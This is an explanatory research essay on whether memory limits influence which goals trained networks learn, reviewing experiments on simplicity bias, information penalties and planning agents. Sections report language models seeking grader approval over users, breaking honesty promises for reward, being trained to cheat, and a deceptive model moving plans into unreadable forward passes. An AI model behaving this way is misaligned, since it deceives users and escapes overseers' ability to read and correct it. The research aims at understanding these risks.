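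Whether memory adds to description length depends on how the length is measured. In a construction where extra positions at the start of a transformer's context hold the program, a careful encoding takes the program's length plus the logarithm of the number of memory positions. A 1,000-bit program in a transformer with a million positions therefore takes about 1,020 bits, plus a constant. An encoding that also describes the unused positions grows in proportion to the available memory, and also grows with the available time if the layers don't share weights. Even this crude encoding penalizes the transformer's capacity, not how much of it a program uses, so it would give no reason to prefer depth-first search over breadth-first search in the same transformer.

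Shaw and colleagues then tested one such objective on *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They compared transformers that started from random weights with one whose starting weights they set by hand. All of them fitted the training strings perfectly. On longer strings, the hand-initialised one scored 100%, while a randomly initialised one trained with the same objective scored 60.4%, barely better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The hand-initialised one had a description length of about 870 bits, compared with 2.8 million bits for the randomly initialised one. The objective strongly favoured the simple solution, but gradient descent did not find it from random weights. In a simpler test, the researchers traced a similar failure to the way the encoding adapted during training, so a better optimisation method might succeed.

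A machine that reads the string one symbol at a time needs to remember only one bit to compute parity. A transformer reads the whole string at once, so the experiment doesn't test a memory penalty directly, but it shows that a penalty can be correct in theory and still fail to determine what a network learns.

### Ways of limiting memory on purpose

Developers can also restrict memory deliberately, usually to save money or to improve generalisation. Only some of their methods would discourage something like the million-step clock.

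The simplest way to limit memory is to give a recurrent network a small hidden state. This discourages a clock only when the task fills nearly all of the state, because a 20-bit counter takes up only about 0.24% of a state with 512 16-bit values. The pressure increases if developers try several sizes and keep the smallest one that performs well, because the task then leaves little room for anything else.

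Adding noise to a network's internal values makes the limit tighter. A value with signal power S and noise power N can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per use on average. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 to one, that is two bits, however precisely the hardware stores the value. Noise alone restricts memory only weakly, because the network can make its signals larger, but noise combined with a penalty on signal power penalises memory use. Carrying one bit in each of 20 values takes a total signal power of at least 60 times the noise power in one value, while carrying all 20 bits in a single value takes about a trillion times that noise power. A clock would therefore have to spread its count over many values and correct errors at every step to stop them from accumulating.

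A more direct method adds a penalty for information to the loss. Developers choose a reference distribution for the hidden state and penalise the network for how far, in bits, its state departs from that distribution. On average, this penalty is at least as large as the information the state holds about past inputs. Like statistical complexity, the penalty is an average, so it hardly discourages a mode of behaviour that the agent almost never enters.

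The choice of reference distribution matters even more for a clock. With a fixed reference, a counter that is equally likely to show any of a million values incurs a penalty of about 20 bits at every step. In some designs, the network instead predicts the reference from its previous state, so the penalty applies only to information added by the latest observation. A counter's next value follows entirely from its last one, so it would incur almost no penalty. Such a design discourages an agent from taking in new information but not from keeping what it already has. A six-bit record of where the coin appeared would be penalised once, and the agent could then keep it for the rest of the level with almost no further penalty.

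Developers often compress a transformer's attention cache. Storing its numbers with four bits instead of 16 would shrink the cache of the 32-layer transformer described earlier from about a million bits per token to about 262,000. Since each token adds at most 17 bits of new information, this may save a lot of hardware memory without forcing the model to forget anything. Deleting old tokens from the cache is a stricter limit, because the model loses any information from them that later tokens have not preserved. If developers apply either method only after training, it can damage a learned behaviour but cannot influence which behaviour training selects. Influencing that selection requires applying the limit during training or adding a penalty to the loss for each token the model keeps.

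Developers who train models to reason in writing often subtract a small amount of reward for every token. Each token is both another step of computation and another piece of text that the model cannot erase, so this penalizes time and memory together. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token loses 0.0001, reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens loses more than a correct answer earns. Depth-first search would need at least 100 million tokens to write out its 100 million evaluations, so this penalty removes the advantage that a pure memory penalty gives to slow, exhaustive search.

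A length penalty also discourages a deceptive model from writing out its plans. At the same rate, writing 200 tokens about whether to play along would reduce its reward by 0.02 points in every episode. But the model could avoid that loss by storing the decision in its weights or reaching it within a single forward pass, where overseers could no longer read the reasoning. A model that can run code can also write a search program in a few hundred tokens and let another computer examine the 100 million positions. The time and memory that computer uses don't reduce the model's reward unless the developers count them too.

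## What experiments show about memory and learned goals

In several experiments, researchers trained networks on data that more than one strategy fits, then tested which strategy the networks learned. These experiments come closer than theorems about norms and volume to settling which of two goals a trained network will pursue. The researchers varied the amount of data, the number of tasks, the information an agent takes in and the length of training, but none of them varied memory by itself.

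### Shortcuts in small and large datasets

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. The sender can describe a rule that predicts the labels and then correct the rule's mistakes:

total bits = L + N × e

L is the length of the rule in bits, and e is the average number of bits it takes to correct each prediction. A long, accurate rule gives a lower total than a short, inaccurate one only when N is large enough. For example, correcting a rule that is right 75% of the time takes about 0.81 bits per prediction. If that rule takes 100 bits to describe and a perfect one takes 1,000, the perfect rule gives the lower total once there are more than about 1,100 images.

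To test whether networks change rules in the same way, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did for 75% of images. After training, the researchers shuffled one cue at a time in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

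In another task, shape agreed with the label in only 85% of images. Red went with one label in half of the images and with the other label in the rest, and a column of pixels at the edge showed which half an image belonged to. To use colour, a network had to learn 100 arbitrary pixel patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on shape, but those trained on more relied on the patterns, which would not help on images with new patterns.

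Across many versions of these tasks, the dataset size at which networks switched cues correlated with the size the formula predicted (correlation 0.976). The networks switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change.

These results support a bias towards short descriptions, where a rule counts as short if a network can learn it from few examples. Marty and colleagues estimate L by training networks on larger and larger samples and adding up the extra error they make before they fully learn the rule. By this measure, pretraining can shorten a complicated rule, because a pretrained network has already learned part of it. Working memory played no role in the comparison, since every network had the same width and processed one image at a time.

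If two goals fit the training data equally well, as in the original CoinRun levels, they have the same e, so the goal with the lower L has the lower total for any N.

### Memorising tasks or learning a rule

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied which of two strategies transformers learn. In one of their three settings, the network sees a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Every training series comes from one of D urns. The network can memorise the D urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the proportions from the balls drawn so far. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but only estimating works on new ones.

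With few urns the transformers memorised, and with many they estimated. For intermediate numbers of urns, they learned to estimate first and then went over to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression and in a classification task, and describe all three with one formula:

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔE − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔE is how much lower memorising's average error is, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data for each strategy with standard compression software. They raised each compressed size to a power β before taking the difference, so the formula has three numbers to fit, α, β and γ. After fitting these to some combinations of D and N, they could predict the transformers' behaviour on the others. In linear regression, the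 formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

The number of urns affects ΔK because a memorising network has to store every urn in its weights. The two strategies differ much less in the working memory they need, since both predictions depend only on the counts of each colour so far. With eight colours and 128 balls, those counts take about 37 bits. The memorising network also needs scratch space to compare the counts with the stored urns, but it could in principle do this one urn at a time. The experiment therefore provides evidence about weight storage but little about working memory.

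It is also possible that storage isn't the cause. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (2024) proposes that one part of a network memorises and another generalises. Each part learns more slowly as the other removes more of the error, so the outcome depends on which learns faster. The paper leaves open whether limits on capacity matter in other cases.

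*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) also emphasises speed, arguing that transformers first adopt whichever strategy is easier to learn. One of its tasks uses 1,623 handwritten characters. A transformer can store each character's label in its weights or read the label from examples in its context, so the two strategies use different kinds of memory. Reducing the number of characters to 100 drastically changed the course of learning. The transformer then had fewer labels to store, but it also needed less time to encounter them all. If each episode showed one random character, seeing all 1,623 would take about 12,900 episodes on average, while seeing all 100 would take about 520. Explanations based on storage and on learning speed therefore both predict that having fewer characters favours memorising.

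Reinforcement learning can follow a similar path from simple to complex. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), agents in a grid world began with simple, high-regret policies and moved in sudden steps to complex, low-regret ones. The measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient, depends on how many nearby weight settings perform almost equally well. Like the volume in the theorems, it measures how precisely training must set the weights, not how much the agent remembers while it acts.

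### Agents that pay for observations

A more direct way to test economy is to penalise an agent for the information it uses. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, did this for what an agent takes in from its observations. A camera on a car may deliver millions of bits, but staying in lane takes only a few bits about the car's position. At each step, their method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

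adjusted reward = reward − λ × (log φ − log m)

The agent turns each observation into an internal representation. φ is the probability of that representation given the observation, and m is the probability the agent's predictor assigned to it beforehand. If the agent predicted the representation perfectly, φ equals m and there is no penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the penalty as counting every bit of an observation and subtracting the bits the agent predicted.

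The refund lets agents perform well with very little information. In a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, an agent trained with the method achieved a return of 3,562. An agent with a recurrent network and a simpler information penalty reached 1,978, and agents that compressed each observation separately reached around 530.

The penalty also changed how agents behaved. In a driving simulator, agents earned rewards for driving as fast as possible without hitting anyone. Those with a strict limit overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front. Agents took in more bits when another car was within 15 metres, so they took in less information by staying more than 30 metres away.

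Most of the other tests measured robustness. Agents with a strict limit performed better when the researchers withheld observations, tampered with them, made a simulated robot heavier or reduced its friction. These agents often received less reward on the training task, which Eysenbach and colleagues describe as the main limitation of their method.

The cautious drivers pursued a slightly different goal from the original reward, because the penalty made them maximise predictability too. But none of these tests made the agents choose between an intended goal and a proxy that had earned the same reward in training. The tests therefore show that an information penalty can change behaviour and improve robustness, but not which goal generalises.

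Such a penalty may not help in CoinRun. It is the same for an agent that always goes right and for one that goes right unless it sees the coin somewhere else. On the original levels the coin is never anywhere else, so checking for it yields no information on average.

The method also does not penalise memory. It uses the design in which the network predicts its own next state, so a counter would incur almost no penalty. When an observation was missing, the agent filled the gap with a prediction from the previous step, so it relied more on carried state when it observed less. Penalising observations can therefore encourage an agent to use its memory, the opposite of what a memory penalty would do.

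### Plans inside recurrent agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a recurrent agent called DRC that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers had not given it a world-model or a search procedure.

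The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal values, to look for concepts a planner would need. They then traced how plans formed inside the agent. Finally, they altered the plans and confirmed that this changed the agent's behaviour. This last step matters because a probe can find information the network never uses.

The plans appeared at the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra computation before acting. If an agent plays better after a few extra steps with the board unchanged, it must have carried partial results from one step to the next, because the repeated frames contain no new information. Extra steps don't change the number of weights or the size of the hidden state, so they are an unusually clean way to vary computation alone.

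The agent's search method is relevant to what a memory penalty predicts. Bush and colleagues found that the agent's search strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, which considers many possibilities at once, working both forward from the start and backward from the goal. If the agent in the eight-move puzzle described earlier knew the final position it wanted and could trace moves backward, searching four moves from each end would produce about 20,000 positions instead of 100 million. But storing the 10,000 positions from one end would take two million bits, whereas depth-first search needs about 250.

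The Sokoban agent thus appears to use more memory to save time, while a learner that minimised length and memory would probably take more time to save memory. One would expect this of a network that has a fixed-size hidden state, gets no reward for leaving it idle and has only a few steps to compute. The architecture may also have encouraged parallel search. DRC applies the same weights at every square of the board, so it can extend plans in many places at once without more weights. An agent with different hardware limits might search differently.

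Bush and colleagues found evidence that an agent had learned to search, but this evidence concerns how the agent plans. It doesn't show whether the agent would plan toward a proxy goal if training had left the goal ambiguous.

Other recurrent agents learn to use their memory for several purposes at once. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to explore randomly generated arenas, find food and survive. The agents learned to remember food patches and to plan ahead implicitly, which the researchers needed neuroscience methods to detect. Once an agent remembers where the food is, it needs no extra memory to adopt the goal of returning to one particular patch, so a memory penalty would not steer it towards goals it can see.

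### What reinforcement learning instils in language models

In language models, a well-studied proxy is the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that seeks this approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Training in more varied situations may not distinguish the two models, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward in the new situations too.

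Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards, giving each copy opposite claims. They then gave both copies the same task. The more the copies' behaviour differed in line with those claims, the more the model was seeking reward. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested.

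They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

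As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader. Results on 14 coding evaluations showed the same trend on average, although its strength varied. The supposed preferences in those evaluations were about trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

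The o3 versions came from a single run and differed in how much training they had received, so a difference in network size cannot explain the result. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models come to track the grader because this is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, an explanation that does not involve memory.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The amount or variety of training could explain the difference, but so could the models themselves or how firmly the documents changed their beliefs.

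### Why general strategies spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for such changes. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. In the simplest case, an update to the model makes some of its possible outputs more likely and others less likely. Let w be the factor by which an output's probability changes, and let z be 1 if the output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

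change in the share of outputs with the trait = covariance of w and z

If 20% of outputs show a trait and the update makes them 1.1 times as likely on average, the share rises to 22%. The trait can spread without causing the reward. In the paper's small simulated policy, rewards depended only on the quality of actions, but a separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when negatively correlated. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

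Using little memory is also a trait, so the same equation applies to it. If outputs that take less memory to produce earn no more reward than others, reinforcement won't make low memory use more common. A penalty for every written token would make low memory use correlate with reward, as would a memory limit tight enough that wasting memory lowered the score.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how variety in training environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, split evenly among the environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets 100 updates if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 1,000 either way, provided that learning in one environment carries over to the others. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare, though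 the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed.

Generality alone does not make a strategy harmful. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over from one environment to another but has nothing to do with seeking reward. In a separate comment, a reader took the model to mean that reward-seeking prevails if it transfers well enough to outweigh how easily the network learns separate skills.

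Frequent reinforcement and economy of storage are different mechanisms, but they are hard to tell apart because both favour general strategies. One strategy for 100 environments is reinforced more often than a habit specific to one of them. It also takes less weight storage than 100 separate habits, so a penalty on program length would favour it too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour an AI with a single goal for all contexts because widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced more often, or because of regularisation or Occam's razor. To separate these explanations, one could train networks of different sizes on the same environments with the same number of updates. Smaller networks should rely more on general strategies if storage matters. If only the frequency of reinforcement matters, size should make little difference, unless it also changes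 how quickly the networks learn each skill.

Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect reward-seekers instead of schemers. A schemer needs extra computation that makes it seek reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If training never uses the part that would make it stop, that part might disappear, leaving an AI that just seeks reward. The argument resembles Rubinstein's, in which players delete states they never use, but it does not need a memory penalty. Weight decay could shrink the unused weights even if they took up no working memory.

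### Memory, weights and computation change together

Training a narrower network to test the effect of memory also reduces the number of weights and the computation per step. In a simple recurrent layer, every hidden value affects every hidden value at the next step, so a layer with h values has h² recurrent weights and performs about h² multiplications per step. Going from 512 values to 256 halves the state carried between steps, but it cuts the recurrent weights to a quarter, from 262,144 to 65,536, and the multiplications by the same proportion. At 16 bits per number, the carried state shrinks by 4,096 bits and weight storage by more than three million.

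If the narrower network learned a different goal, the experimenter could not tell whether the cause was less memory, a shorter maximum description or less computation. Cohen and colleagues' comparison of hand-picked network widths across Gym tasks has the same problem.

When Wurgaft and colleagues widened their transformers' feedforward layers, the networks memorised more, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially with width. They used width as a stand-in for the number of parameters and suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less. But a wider layer also holds more values at once and performs more computation, so the result is compatible with a limit on any of the three.

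Other changes to a network separate these resources better:

| Change | Carried state | Number of weights | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the width of a simple recurrent layer | Halved | Recurrent weights cut to a quarter | Recurrent part cut to a quarter |
| Widen a transformer's feedforward layers | Unchanged | More | More |
| Give a recurrent agent extra thinking steps | Unchanged | Unchanged | More |
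| Round each carried value from 16 bits to 8 | Halved | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Rounding the carried values comes closest to varying memory alone. An experiment could use the variant of CoinRun in which the coin appears briefly in one of 64 places and then becomes invisible. Most training levels would have the coin at the right-hand end, with a few exceptions so that not every agent learned just to go right. The experimenter would train agents with different amounts of rounding, then test them with the coin elsewhere and count how many returned to where they had seen it. Even the coarsest rounding would have to leave enough memory for the six bits that record the coin's place and for whatever the rest of the game requires. Otherwise the agent could not pursue the remembered goal, and the experiment would measure its abilities instead of its preferences.

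Rounding can also make a network harder to train, which might change its goal for reasons unrelated to memory. Having a second set of agents play the same levels with the coin always visible could control for this, since neither goal would require remembering the coin. If more rounding made agents go right only when the coin was invisible, memory would be the likely cause.

Such an experiment would need many agents, because the random seed alone can change what a network learns to pursue. Suppose 50% of agents with plenty of memory go right, compared with 70% of agents with little memory. The experimenter would need about 93 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. That is practical in a small game, since the follow-up study of colour and shape preferences trained far more.
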